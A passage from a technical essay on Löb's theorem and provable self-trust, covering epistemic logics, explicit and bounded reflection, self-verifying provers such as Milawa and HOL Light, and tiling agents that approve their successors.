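*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies these concerns to the standard logics of knowledge and belief. Ahrenbach argues that a logic for humans or advanced artificial agents must allow self-reference, since people can understand sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2". With such sentences, necessitation, distribution and axiom 4 yield Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach says that a logic "crashes" if it yields Löb's theorem for an operator in whose models every world has at least one accessible world.

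By this test, he finds that four logics crash:

- S5 proves axiom 4 from reflection and axiom 5, so Löb's theorem makes every sentence known.
- S4, which Jaakko Hintikka used for knowledge, has reflection and axiom 4 from the start.
- KD45 has axiom 4, and its axiom D then leads to a contradiction.
- Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann's logic combines S5 knowledge with consistent belief. Its agents know what they believe and believe what they know, so they believe that they believe it, which gives axiom 4 for belief too.

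All four results depend on adding the self-referring sentences. Ahrenbach defends this by pointing to common knowledge, which these logics often include. If C means that φ is common knowledge, then C is equivalent to "φ, and everybody knows C". But accepting this does not commit anyone to Löb's sentence L, with L ↔ (□L → φ), because C's self-reference is much safer. In a single world that sees itself, the equivalence for C reduces to C ↔ (φ ∧ C), which holds if C has the same truth value as φ. When φ is false, the equivalence for L reduces to L ↔ ¬L, which no truth value satisfies.

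Ahrenbach drops axiom 4. He also considers giving up reflection for knowledge, which would leave an agent sure of its knowledge only case by case, but sets this aside because it would need a substantial philosophical defence. He keeps axiom D because without it, a logic of belief would only describe agents that may contradict themselves, instead of setting a standard for reasoning.

Both replacement logics have an operator K for knowledge and an operator B for belief. They share these principles:

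- distribution for K and for B;
- necessitation for K;
- Kφ → φ;
- Kφ → Bφ;
- ¬B⊥.

The "Reasonable" and "Supported" logics differ in one further axiom. The Reasonable logic has Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ, so an agent that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ. The Supported logic has the weaker Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ, which only requires that an agent that believes φ not know that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach rejects the stronger axiom Bφ → BKφ because an agent that believes it knows whatever it believes would again satisfy axiom 4 for belief.

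An agent in either logic can therefore know something without knowing that it knows it, and believe something without believing that it believes it. It also loses axiom 5, so it can fail to know something without knowing that it doesn't know it. In exchange, Löb's axiom does not follow for belief. Ahrenbach shows this with a countermodel in which a world w sees v, v sees only itself, and p is false at v. At w, B(Bp → p) is true but Bp is false.

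This countermodel leaves out the self-referring sentences that motivated the project. At v, a sentence L with L ↔ (BL → p) would have to satisfy L ↔ ¬L, so the model cannot contain it. The knowledge operator has a more serious problem, because it has both reflection and necessitation. By Montague's argument in Dean's form, these are inconsistent if there is a sentence λ with ⊢ λ ↔ ¬Kλ, and Ahrenbach's general form for self-referring sentences includes λ. Dropping axiom 4 blocks Löb's proof but not Montague's shorter one, so both of Ahrenbach's logics are inconsistent for the reflective agents he has in mind.

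### The lock under knowledge and belief

Knowledge with reflection initially seems ideal for the storage prover. If the prover unlocks only when it knows s, then g → Ks. Reflection gives Ks → s, so g → s follows, which is the safety certificate that T could not provide in general. S5 gives the same certificate, so the result does not depend on Ahrenbach's changes.

It does depend on s being independent of the lock. Suppose the prover follows the two-way rule for knowledge, g ↔ K(g → s):

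1. By the rule, g implies K(g → s), which by reflection implies g → s. So ⊢ g → s.
2. By necessitation, ⊢ K(g → s), and by the rule, ⊢ g.
3. Steps 1 and 2 give ⊢ s.

The prover concludes that no forbidden write ever occurs, whatever the disk software does. The lock's rule supplies all the self-reference, so keeping K as an operator doesn't prevent the problem.

The designer could use belief instead, with the rule g ↔ B(g → s). Neither of Ahrenbach's logics proves Bs → s, so the agent has no general argument from its belief in s to s. The rule can also make the theory inconsistent. Suppose the theory refutes s:

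1. K(g → s) implies g → s by reflection. It also implies B(g → s), and hence g. So K(g → s) implies s, and since ⊢ ¬s, we have ⊢ ¬K(g → s).
2. By necessitation, the agent knows ¬K(g → s), and therefore also believes it.
3. In both logics, the agent may not believe g → s in that case. So ⊢ ¬B(g → s), and by the rule, ⊢ ¬g.
4. From ¬g it follows that g → s, so necessitation gives ⊢ K(g → s), which contradicts step 1.

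Removing K and the axioms that mention it leaves a belief operator with necessitation, distribution and D. These are consistent even when belief is a predicate over arithmetic, which can be shown by interpreting belief in stages. At stage 0 the agent believes nothing, and at each later stage it believes exactly the sentences that were true at the stage before. Distribution and D hold from stage 1 onwards. Any proof uses necessitation only finitely many times, so its conclusion is true from some stage onwards. Since ⊥ is never true, it can't be proved. The sentence λ, which is true when the agent does not believe it, changes truth value at every stage.

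This logic is too weak to make the lock safe. Consider two worlds, a and b, that each see only the other. Let s be false at both, and let g be true at a and false at b. At a, the agent believes g → s, because g is false at b. At b, the agent does not believe g → s, because g is true and s is false at a. The two-way rule therefore holds at both worlds, but at a the lock is open, s is false, and the agent does not believe s. With provability, axiom 4 prevents this, because it makes g imply □g.

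### Trust as an axiom

Newer logics of trust still include such principles. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025) labels each belief with the data an agent uses and the data it trusts. Under its Trust axiom, agents believe that beliefs based on the same trusted data are true. When the outer and inner beliefs also use the same data, the axiom becomes □(□φ → φ). Beliefs that depend on no trusted data satisfy full reflection. The logic is sound for its models, and its language has no diagonal lemma. If belief were a predicate instead of an operator, the earlier argument from trust would show that the agent believes a contradiction.

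*Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge* (2026) connects trust with a logic of knowledge that weakens reflection to □φ → ¬¬φ. In intuitionistic logic, ¬¬φ does not generally imply φ, so an agent could, it seems, trust a proof without fully asserting its conclusion. The logic also includes the principle φ → □φ, which is plausible if asserting φ requires a proof that the agent could check.

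The weakening does not prevent the contradiction from self-reference. Let λ again be a sentence such that ⊢ λ ↔ ¬□λ. If λ holds, then so do ¬□λ and □λ, so ⊢ ¬λ. But □λ implies ¬¬λ, so ⊢ ¬□λ and hence ⊢ λ, which contradicts ⊢ ¬λ.

For the storage prover, □s → ¬¬s is as strong as □s → s, because the safety sentence s has the form "for every step n, it is not the case that a forbidden write occurs at step n." Intuitionistic logic does allow the inference from ¬¬s to s for sentences of this form.

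## Forms of self-trust that a prover can prove

The logics of knowledge and belief allow self-trust by changing what □ means. If □ still means provability in T, a consistent T cannot prove reflection for every sentence. But it can prove weaker statements about a single finished proof, about all proofs up to a fixed length, and about a new proof checker that accepts only what the old one could.

### A proof in hand

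Write n:φ for "the number n codes a proof of φ", so that □φ means that n:φ holds for some n. For any particular n and φ, T proves n:φ → φ, a principle called explicit reflection. A machine can check whether n codes a proof of φ, and either answer leads to the same theorem:

- If n codes a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and therefore also n:φ → φ.
- If n does not code a proof of φ, T can confirm this by calculation. It then proves ¬(n:φ), and therefore also n:φ → φ.

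This argument doesn't assume that T is sound or even consistent. If n codes a proof of something false, T proves both the falsehood and the conditional. Explicit reflection lets the storage prover go from "this is a proof of s" to s within a longer argument, but it adds no evidence for s beyond the proof.

T can carry out the two-case argument on codes, so it also proves "for every n, □(n:φ → φ)". *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) gives this as a standard example of a statement that T can prove instance by instance. Blanket reflection would require "for every n, n:φ → φ", which is equivalent to □φ → φ. Removing the box requires an instance of uniform reflection, which T lacks. T has a separate proof for each n, and no single proof can include infinitely many calculations.

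Löb's argument fails if □L is replaced by n:L for a fixed number n. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L with ⊢ L ↔ (n:L → φ). Explicit reflection gives L from n:L, and L and n:L together give φ, so ⊢ n:L → φ, and hence ⊢ L. Löb's original proof then uses necessitation to get □L, from which φ follows. Here φ follows only if n is the code of a proof of L. If T does not prove φ, every proof of L has some other code, so the argument does not reach φ. Montague's argument fails for the same reason. If ⊢ λ ↔ ¬(n:λ), then T proves λ, but if T is consistent, no proof of λ has the code n.

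The prover may instead have a proof of □s, which only establishes that a proof of s exists. For this case, Gadsby cites Nogina's result that if T proves no false existence claims, it proves n:□s → s for each n. If n codes a proof of □s, then □s is true, so T proves s. Otherwise T refutes n:□s. The condition on T is necessary, because the theory U from the first section proves □s for every s. If n codes U's proof of □s and U does not prove s, then U does not prove n:□s → s.

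### The logic of proofs

Sergei Artemov's logic of proofs, developed in the 1990s, has explicit reflection as an axiom. It replaces the box with terms that stand for proofs, and t:φ means that t is a proof of φ. Its other axioms describe operations on proofs:

- t:φ → φ
- s:(φ → ψ) → (t:φ → (s·t):ψ), where s·t applies one proof to another
- t:φ → !t:(t:φ), where !t is a proof that t is a proof of φ
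- s:φ → (s+t):φ and t:φ → (s+t):φ, where s+t combines two proofs

In these axioms, s is a term for a proof, not the safety sentence. The logic also has constants that name proofs of the axioms. Replacing every term with a box turns the first three axioms into reflection, distribution and axiom 4, the main axioms of S4. Artemov proved that, conversely, every theorem of S4 can be turned into a theorem of the logic of proofs by replacing its boxes with suitable terms. For example, the trust principle □(□φ → φ) becomes c:(t:φ → φ), where the constant c names a proof of the first axiom.

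This interprets S4 in terms of proofs, although S4's box cannot mean provability in T. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) traces explicit reflection to a 1938 lecture by Gödel. Artemov and Strassen proved it independently in 1992.

### Can PA prove that it is consistent?

When φ is ⊥, explicit reflection becomes ¬(n:⊥), which means that n does not code a proof of a contradiction. PA proves this separately for every n. Artemov argues that this infinite series of statements is what Hilbert meant by consistency, and that PA can prove it.

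He objects to the usual sentence, ¬□⊥, because its "for every number" also covers the infinite elements in nonstandard models of PA, which come after all the ordinary numbers. In some of these models, an infinite element satisfies the formula for coding a proof of ⊥. PA's axioms cannot exclude such an element, even though it codes no actual finite proof. *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) already argued that the single sentence distorts the original notion of consistency. Still, ¬□⊥ is true of the ordinary numbers exactly when PA is consistent. The dispute is about which statement PA has to prove to count as proving its consistency.

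PA cannot list infinitely many proofs, so Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, uses what he calls a selector proof. This consists of a computable function r and a finite PA-proof that, for every x, r(x) codes a proof of the statement numbered x. For consistency, r handles a given derivation d as follows:

1. Compute a bound on the complexity of the formulas in d.
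2. Use a definition of truth for formulas up to that complexity. PA has such a definition for each bound, although it cannot define truth for all its formulas at once.
3. Show that every axiom in d is true by this definition and that the rules preserve truth, so every line of d is true.
4. Since 0 = 1 is not true by this definition, d does not end with it.

PA proves that this procedure always works. Artemov concludes that a proof of a system's consistency can be formalised within that system. He accepts Gödel's theorem but rejects the common interpretation that it makes such proofs impossible.

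One objection is that an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. Artemov replies that the formal version only shows that an ordinary mathematical argument used no assumptions beyond PA. That argument must also be convincing on its own, and it would fail if PA were inconsistent.

This requirement matters because there is a much simpler selector. Given x, it checks whether x codes a proof of ⊥. If not, it proves ¬(x:⊥) by calculation. If so, it derives ¬(x:⊥) from the contradiction. PA proves that this selector works too, and the same construction works for any theory with enough arithmetic, including an inconsistent one. Artemov describes this selector and excludes it because it does not come from a genuine consistency argument. He points out that the traditional view also depends on such a judgment, since it has to exclude artificial consistency formulas that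 PA does prove. The comparison is fair, but it means that the evidence for consistency comes from the informal argument, which takes PA's axioms for granted.

In *Proving Unprovability*, Whittle (2017) raised a similar problem for an older approach, which accepts a proof only if no proof of the opposite is as short or shorter. A theory with this rule can prove its own consistency, but so could a version of Frege's inconsistent system, so the proof leaves open whether the original theory is consistent.

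Gadsby determines exactly what selector proofs can establish, without taking sides on Artemov's interpretation. Let F(x) be a property that a machine can check for each x. T has a selector proof of F if and only if T proves that if T is consistent, then F(x) holds for every x. For Artemov's series, T only has to prove "if T is consistent, then T is consistent". The condition fails for a theory that contains T and the axiom ¬□⊥, so T has no selector proof of that theory's consistency.

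The criterion also applies to the storage prover. Let F(n) be "no forbidden write occurs at step n". In the earlier example of a dangerous function under the two-way rule, s was equivalent to ¬g, and g was equivalent to □⊥. T therefore proves ¬□⊥ → s, so it has a selector proof of F even though it does not prove s. For any given step, the prover can prove that no forbidden write occurs at that step.

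Artemov says his result removes a perceived barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI. The storage prover benefits less than this suggests, because it needs ¬□⊥ as a single premise to prove that the lock stays shut, and a selector proof does not provide that premise.

PA can turn a selector proof into an ordinary proof in one case, when all the proofs that the selector produces use axioms from a fixed finite part W of PA. PA proves reflection for W, so it can conclude "for every x, F(x)". A storage prover that reasons in PA could therefore rely on a machine that reasons in W without seeing its proofs. Artemov's consistency proof needs ever more of PA's induction axioms as the derivations become more complex, so no finite part is enough for it.

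### Proofs up to a fixed length

Let □ₙφ mean that φ has a proof of at most n symbols. For each fixed n, T proves □ₙφ → φ, because only finitely many proofs are that short. If one of them proves φ, T proves φ. Otherwise, T can check them all and prove ¬□ₙφ. The single statement "for every n, □ₙφ → φ" is equivalent to □φ → φ, so T proves it only if T proves φ.

With bounded reflection, the prover can approve a plan before anyone has found the proof it depends on. If machine 2 unlocks the function only after finding a proof of s that is at most 1,000 symbols long, machine 1 can use □₁₀₀₀s → s to show that unlocking is safe.

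If T proves φ, then □ₙφ → φ is easy to prove, since it follows from φ and n only has to be written down. If T does not prove φ, checking every candidate proof takes far too long. An alphabet of 30 symbols gives more than 10¹⁴⁷ strings of 100 symbols.

Shorter proofs exist, as Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s. For a theory T such as PA, the shortest proof that T has no proof of a contradiction in n symbols or fewer is at most polynomial in n and at least some fixed positive power of n. These bounds carry over to □ₙφ → φ when T does not prove φ, because proving this conditional amounts to showing in T + ¬φ that no short proof leads to a contradiction. The prover can therefore establish bounded trust in advance with proofs whose length grows at a manageable rate, though it does keep growing with n.

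### Löb's theorem with a length limit

A designer might prefer a single argument that works for whatever limit the machine has. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows what happens then. Let p(k) be a statement about a machine with the setting k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length. The theorem has three hypotheses:

- The proof system can represent computable functions, write a number k in about log k symbols, and use abbreviations.
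- T proves, in a single theorem, that for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k).
- The limit f is computable and grows fast enough.

How fast the limit f(k) must grow depends on a function E, which bounds the length of proofs about proofs. If φ has a proof of k symbols, T can prove in at most E(k) symbols that this proof exists. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed every constant multiple of E(c log k). Critch expects E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in practical systems, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k. The limit f(k) = k is more than enough.

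The theorem then guarantees that T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, but it does not give the threshold's value.

The proof follows Löb's, with a limit for each step. It uses limits a(k) and b(k) such that a(k) grows faster than log k, b(k) grows faster than E(a(k)), and f(k) grows faster than b(k).

1. A version of the diagonal lemma with a variable gives a formula L(k) such that T proves L(k) ↔ (□_a(k) L(k) → p(k)) for every k.
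2. Suppose □_a(k) L(k). For large k, T can prove this fact within b(k) symbols.
3. Combining the two proofs with the equivalence for L gives a proof of p(k). Its length is at most a(k) + b(k) plus a multiple of log k, which is below f(k) for large k.
4. By the second hypothesis, p(k) follows. So T proves □_a(k) L(k) → p(k) for all large k, and this is equivalent to L(k).
5. T now has one proof, of some fixed length N, that L(k) holds for all large k. To get a proof for a particular k, it only has to substitute that number, which takes about 2N + log k symbols in total, plus a constant. For large k this is less than a(k), so □_a(k) L(k) holds.
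6. Steps 4 and 5 give p(k).

Step 5 explains why limiting proof length does not prevent the Löbian effect. The length of the proof of L(k) grows only as fast as the number of digits in k, so the proof fits within the limit when k is large enough.

This does not conflict with bounded reflection. For a fixed unprovable φ, T proves □ₙφ → φ for each n, but the proofs get longer as n grows. The theorem requires a single proof that covers every n, and T has no such proof.

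For the storage prover, let p(k) be "a machine with search limit k never makes a forbidden write". Suppose T could prove that, for every k, a proof of p(k) with at most k symbols guarantees that p(k) is true. T would then prove that all machines with large enough limits are safe, whatever the disk software does. If T is sound and some of these machines are unsafe, T cannot prove the guarantee for all k at once, though it can prove it for each particular k.

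Under Henkin's rule, the prover unlocks if it proves that it unlocks. The lock also opens when the proof search is limited to k symbols, for large k, though one might expect the search to run out first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether two FairBots with limited proof searches cooperate, and he reports that none of them at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

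### New rules that prove nothing new

A prover can also give itself a faster way to check proofs. Suppose checker 1 accepts only the basic steps of T, while checker 2 also accepts shortcuts that make proofs shorter. Let □₁φ and □₂φ mean that the respective checker accepts some proof of φ. Before switching to checker 2, the prover must show that □₂φ → □₁φ for every φ. If this is true, checker 2 is conservative, meaning that every sentence it can prove is one that checker 1 can also prove.

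This condition avoids Löb's theorem because it compares two kinds of provability without requiring that provable statements be true. T can often prove the condition by describing how to expand each shortcut into basic steps. For example, suppose that going from "A or B" to "B or A" is not a basic step. The expansion starts with "A or B", adds "not A or A", and combines the two lines into "B or A" with the cut rule. Checker 2 can then accept the change of order as a single step.

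However, a sound T cannot certify every harmless shortcut. Suppose checker 2 accepts φ whenever it receives a checker-1 proof of □₁φ. To approve it, T would have to prove □₁□₁φ → □₁φ for every φ. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove □₁φ for every φ, including ⊥, so it would prove its own inconsistency. A sound T therefore cannot approve checker 2, even though checker 2 would accept only theorems of T.

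Because the theory U proves □₁φ for every φ, it also proves □₂φ → □₁φ, even if the new checker □₂ accepts every sentence, including contradictions. So a proof of □₂φ → □₁φ protects the prover only if the theory that proves it is reliable about existence claims.

### Milawa

Jared Davis used this method to build the theorem prover Milawa for his 2009 dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover*. Its core, or kernel, is a 1,700-line Lisp program. The first 800 lines are the Level 1 checker, which accepts only proofs written in basic steps. Ten more checkers build on it. Level 2 adds rules of propositional logic, Level 3 adds facts about basic functions, Level 10 adds conditional rewriting, and Level 11 accepts sequences of automated proof methods as single steps.

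The kernel has a command called "switch" that replaces its current checker. According to *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, installing a new checker takes three steps:

1. The user defines the new checker as a function in Milawa's logic.
2. The user proves its fidelity claim, using the checker currently in place. This claim states that whenever the new checker accepts a proof, there is a Level 1 proof of the same formula.
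3. The user enters the switch command. If the fidelity claim is among the kernel's theorems, the kernel uses the new checker from then on. If it is not, the kernel stops with an error.

The switch corresponds to the lock's privilege g, and the fidelity claim corresponds to its safety sentence s. The kernel grants g only after it has a finished proof of s. Whether s is true does not depend on whether the switch happens, so the circularity in the rule g ↔ □(g → s) does not arise.

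Each new level relies on the one before. Suppose the current checker is faithful to Level 1 and accepts a proof of the next fidelity claim. Then the claim has a Level 1 proof. If Level 1 is sound, the claim is true, so the next checker is also faithful. The same reasoning can be repeated for each level up to Level 11, and no checker has to prove that Level 1 is sound.

The earlier sections assumed that T has an accurate description of the prover's program. Milawa has to ensure this because the fidelity claim is about a function in the logic, while the kernel runs a Lisp program. The kernel therefore creates the Lisp version from the same definition and does not allow anyone to redefine it later. However, Milawa's logic has no symbol for "there exists", so the fidelity claim uses a function that picks out a Level 1 proof if one exists. No program computes this function, so its Lisp version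 reports an error when run.

#### Proving the fidelity claims

Davis first worked out the proofs in ACL2, an established theorem prover that Milawa closely resembles. He used them only as a plan, so the final result does not depend on ACL2. To show that an automated method is faithful, he wrote a second version that constructs a complete Level 1 proof of each result, and proved that these constructions are always valid. For complex methods such as rewriting, he also wrote a slow version that records every step, and proved that the fast version gives the same results.

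Davis used the Level 11 prover, before trusting it, to find a fidelity proof for every level. These proofs would have been unmanageably large if written out in Level 1 steps, so he translated each one into the language of the level below. Level 1 checks the proof for Level 2, Level 2 checks the proof for Level 3, and so on. If a mistake in the untrusted prover produced a bad proof, the lower checker would reject it.

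After the switch, nobody has to write out the Level 1 proofs. Moore explains in *Milawa* that Davis proved that they exist, and that the trusted checker could check them given enough resources. Some might be too large for any real machine.

#### Sizes, timings and outside verification

| Part | Size |
|---|---|
| Level 1 checker | 100 functions, 800 lines of Lisp |
| Whole kernel, including the checker | 1,700 lines of Lisp |
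| Full theorem prover | 2,000 functions, 100,000 lines |
| Proofs for installing the levels | 13,000 theorems |
| Jitawa, the system that runs the kernel | 8,200 lines of machine code |
| Program that starts Jitawa | 200 lines of C |

*A verified runtime for a verified theorem prover* (Myreen and Davis, 2011) reports that the installation proofs take up 4 gigabytes and contain more than 500 million distinct ordered pairs, which Milawa uses to store proofs. Checking the proofs took 16 hours on a standard Lisp system. Slides for another talk by Myreen and Davis give their size as 8 gigabytes. Even simple theorems need large proofs. Before Milawa accepts a short function that tests whether an item is in a list, it must prove that the function always stops, and these proofs contain about 3.4 million pairs.

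The separate HOL4 proof mentioned in the first section shows that Level 1 is sound, which the fidelity proofs do not show. In it, Davis and Magnus Myreen proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's code follows the logic, and that Jitawa runs this code correctly. Together, these results imply that the kernel never accepts a false statement, even after any number of switches.

This guarantee still depends on HOL4, the accuracy of the processor model, the hardware, and the 200 lines of unverified C. Milawa's user interface is outside the guarantee and lets users skip proofs or add axioms, but the kernel rechecks the finished proofs.

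### HOL Light

HOL Light is a widely used proof assistant whose creator, John Harrison, used it to verify a model of its own kernel. The kernel is about 400 lines of OCaml code. Every theorem is an object of a special type that only the kernel's basic rules can create, so the rest of the program can search for proofs by any method without having to be trusted. Harrison's proof covers the logic and a simplified version of the code, but not the OCaml system that runs it.

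Harrison wanted to prove that HOL Light's logic is sound, which is a stronger claim than Milawa's fidelity claims. By Gödel's theorem, HOL Light cannot prove this about its full logic if that logic is consistent, so he proved two related results. First, he used the full system to prove the soundness of a weaker logic, which lacks the axiom that an infinite set exists. Second, he proved the full logic sound after adding an axiom that there is a set large enough to contain a model of everything the logic can describe. The extended system is related to HOL Light as T′ is to T, so it cannot prove its own soundness either.

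## Passing trust down a chain of successors

Milawa's users prove each new checker faithful to the same fixed checker, Level 1. An agent that builds other agents has a harder job, because its successor will choose actions that nobody has listed in advance, which may include building another successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied such agents in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A design "tiles" if an agent can approve a successor of the same design, which can approve another, and so on without limit.

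### Where approval of an equal fails

The agents in the paper have a goal and take an action only after proving that it serves the goal. For the storage machines, let the goal be s, "no forbidden write ever occurs". If b is the sentence "the machine takes this action", the machine must prove b → s before acting. Doing nothing needs no proof, and we assume it is harmless.

Building a successor is an action like any other. Suppose machine 1 wants to build machine 2, which follows the same rule and reasons in the same theory T. Machine 1 has to prove that s holds if it builds machine 2. It might argue as follows:

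1. Machine 2's program lets it take an action b only if □(b → s).
2. Suppose machine 2 takes b. Then b and □(b → s) are both true.
3. So b → s is true.
4. Since b is true, s follows.

Line 3 requires reflection for b → s, for every b that machine 2 might choose. By Löb's theorem, T proves reflection for b → s only if it proves b → s. Machine 1 can therefore approve a successor of equal strength only if T already proves that every action available to machine 2 is harmless, and in that case machine 2 doesn't need to search for proofs.

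Machine 1 could avoid reflection by working out exactly what machine 2 will do and checking those actions itself, but a successor that predictable would be hardly smarter than machine 1. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require a parent to reason about its successor's actions only in general terms, a requirement they call the Vingean principle.

### Five generations

The simplest remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let L₀ be PA, and let each further level consist of the level below plus uniform reflection for that level. With five levels, the chain looks like this:

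| Machine | Theory | Successors it can approve in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L₄ | those using L₃ or lower |
| 2 | L₃ | those using L₂ or lower |
| 3 | L₂ | those using L₁ or lower |
| 4 | L₁ | those using L₀ |
| 5 | L₀ (PA) | none that use PA |

Machine 1 gets line 3 of the argument from L₄'s reflection axioms for L₃. It doesn't have to consider machine 3 separately, because building machine 3 is one of machine 2's actions, and machine 2 needs an L₃-proof before taking it. Machine 2 finds the proof the same way, from L₃'s reflection axioms for L₂.

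Machine 5 can still act on its own PA-proofs, but it cannot approve a copy of itself. It can approve a successor with a fixed limit on proof length, or one whose possible actions it can prove harmless in advance. Starting the chain at a higher finite level only adds generations. If machine 1 uses the union of all the finite levels, the length of the chain stays open until it chooses a finite level for machine 2. A chain that starts further into the transfinite still ends, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

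The later machines can also prove fewer theorems. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut, and every strategy eventually wins. PA proves this for each height of hydra, but not for all heights at once. However, PA can prove that each height has a PA proof, and uniform reflection lets L₁ infer the general statement from this. Machine 4 can therefore rely on a program whose halting depends on the general statement, but machine 5 cannot.

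### A ladder without a bottom

A chain could go on forever given an endless sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each proving reflection for the next. But if each Tₙ is defined in the obvious way, as PA plus reflection for Tₙ₊₁, then Löb's theorem shows that all of these theories are inconsistent.

1. Suppose □X. Every Tₙ contains PA, so every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
2. Every Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, by reflection for ⊥. So every Tₙ is inconsistent, which is X.
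3. PA can carry out this argument, so PA proves □X → X. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

Step 3 requires PA to prove, for all n at once, that Tₙ proves Tₙ₊₁ consistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prevent PA from proving this by making the axioms conditional. In their version, Tₙ has the axioms ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ), where □ₙ₊₁ means provability in Tₙ₊₁ and ψ(n) means that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

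If ZFC is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n. Each Tₙ can confirm ψ(n) by calculation, so it proves reflection for Tₙ₊₁. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would prove ZFC consistent. The guarded theories are consistent if ZFC is, and every machine in the chain can approve the next, but the theories are unsound.

### Leaving the task to the next machine

The unsoundness shows up when the goal is to do something eventually. Suppose the disk needs at least one backup, on any day. Machine n is in charge on day n and reasons in Tₙ. If Tₙ proves that a later machine will run the backup, machine n leaves it to its successors. Otherwise, machine n runs the backup itself.

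Tₙ can reason that either machine n+1 runs the backup or Tₙ₊₁ proves that a still later machine will. In the second case, reflection for Tₙ₊₁ implies that a later machine does run it. Either way, a machine after machine n runs the backup. This is the proof that machine n needed, so it leaves the task to the next machine. Every other machine does the same, so no machine ever runs the backup.

This is the procrastination paradox. A real machine would search for a limited time and run the backup if it found nothing, but the outcome is the same if the limit is long enough to find this short proof. If the theories were sound, the rule would work, because a machine that skipped the backup would have correctly proved that a later machine runs it.

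The same example shows that T₀ proves a false statement, namely that ZFC is inconsistent. T₀ proves that some machine runs the backup. The argument above can be formalized in T₀, so T₀ also proves that no machine does if ψ(n) holds for every n. T₀ therefore proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, which means that it proves ZFC inconsistent.

A different guard would not help. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models, so none of them is true of the ordinary numbers. The backup argument proves this for any sequence that arithmetic can define, which includes every sequence that a machine can compute.

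If all the machines use a single consistent theory T, the opposite happens. The sentence "a later machine runs the backup" now implies that there is something T does not prove, and therefore that T is consistent. T cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that a later machine will run the backup. The first machine therefore runs the backup itself, even if its successors would have been reliable. Fallenstein and Soares found both kinds of failure in one formal model of self-modifying agents.

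The finite ladder avoids endless delay because it ends. Machines 1 to 4 each leave the backup to the next machine, but machine 5 has no successor, so it runs the backup on the last possible day.

### An endless ladder for safety goals

The theorem rules out only those endless sound sequences in which each theory proves full reflection for the next. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein describes a sequence, developed with Paul Christiano, in which each theory need only prove the next consistent. Let Cₙ be PA plus the axiom "if ψ(n), then Cₙ₊₁ is consistent", with the same ψ as before. If ZFC is consistent, each Cₙ proves ψ(n) by calculation and so proves that Cₙ₊₁ is consistent.

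The proof that C₀ is consistent uses ZFC in an unusual way:

1. Work in ZFC and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC.
2. Since ψ(n) is false, the extra axiom of Cₙ is trivial, and Cₙ proves the same theorems as PA. Cₙ₋₁ is then PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, Cₙ₋₂ is PA plus the consistency of that theory, and so on up to C₀. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent.
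3. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, C₀ is consistent. Equivalently, ZFC proves that if C₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
4. If C₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC could verify this and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent.

C₀ is therefore consistent if ZFC is. The later theories are then consistent too, because if Cₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Cₙ could verify the inconsistency, and since Cₙ also proves Cₙ₊₁ consistent, Cₙ would be inconsistent as well. Their consistency also makes every added axiom true, so the whole sequence is sound.

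The first section's argument shows that consistency is enough for a safety goal like s. If Cₙ₊₁ proved b → s and a forbidden write still followed action b, Cₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in Cₙ, so Cₙ proves reflection for b → s, provided that a bounded calculation can determine whether the machine takes b. Each machine can therefore approve its successor, and the chain can continue indefinitely.

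Each theory in the sequence is strictly weaker than the one before, since Cₙ proves everything that Cₙ₊₁ does and also proves that Cₙ₊₁ is consistent. But Fallenstein shows that the theories' proof-theoretic ordinal, a common measure of strength, stays the same from some point on, because it never rises along the sequence and cannot fall forever. Fallenstein conjectured that it equals PA's ordinal throughout, but had not checked.

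The method covers goals such as "never make a forbidden write" but not goals such as "eventually run a backup". The second kind of goal claims that a certain event exists, and a consistent system can still prove a false existence claim.

### One theory for every generation

In Fallenstein's other remedy, parametric polymorphism, a machine and its successor use exactly the same theory. The theory Tκ adds a constant κ to the language of PA. The constant stands for some number, but Tκ does not specify which. Its new axioms are

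κ > 0 → (□κφ → φ⁻),

where □κ means provability in Tκ, and φ⁻ is φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. If κ is positive, a proof of φ therefore guarantees φ for the next smaller value.

We can show by induction that these axioms are true for every value of κ. When κ is 0, they hold trivially. Suppose they are true when κ is n. Then every theorem of Tκ is true when κ is n, which is what the axioms require when κ is n + 1. So Tκ proves only sentences that are true for every value of κ.

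To use this theory, the storage machines replace s with a goal that mentions κ. A machine in charge at step t acts only if it proves that its action leads to no forbidden write in the κ steps starting at t. Suppose machine 1 is in charge at step t and its proposed action would put machine 2 in charge at step t + 1.

1. If κ is 0, there are no steps to protect.
2. If κ is positive, machine 2 acts only on a Tκ-proof that the κ steps starting at t + 1 are safe. By the axiom, the first κ − 1 of those steps really are safe.
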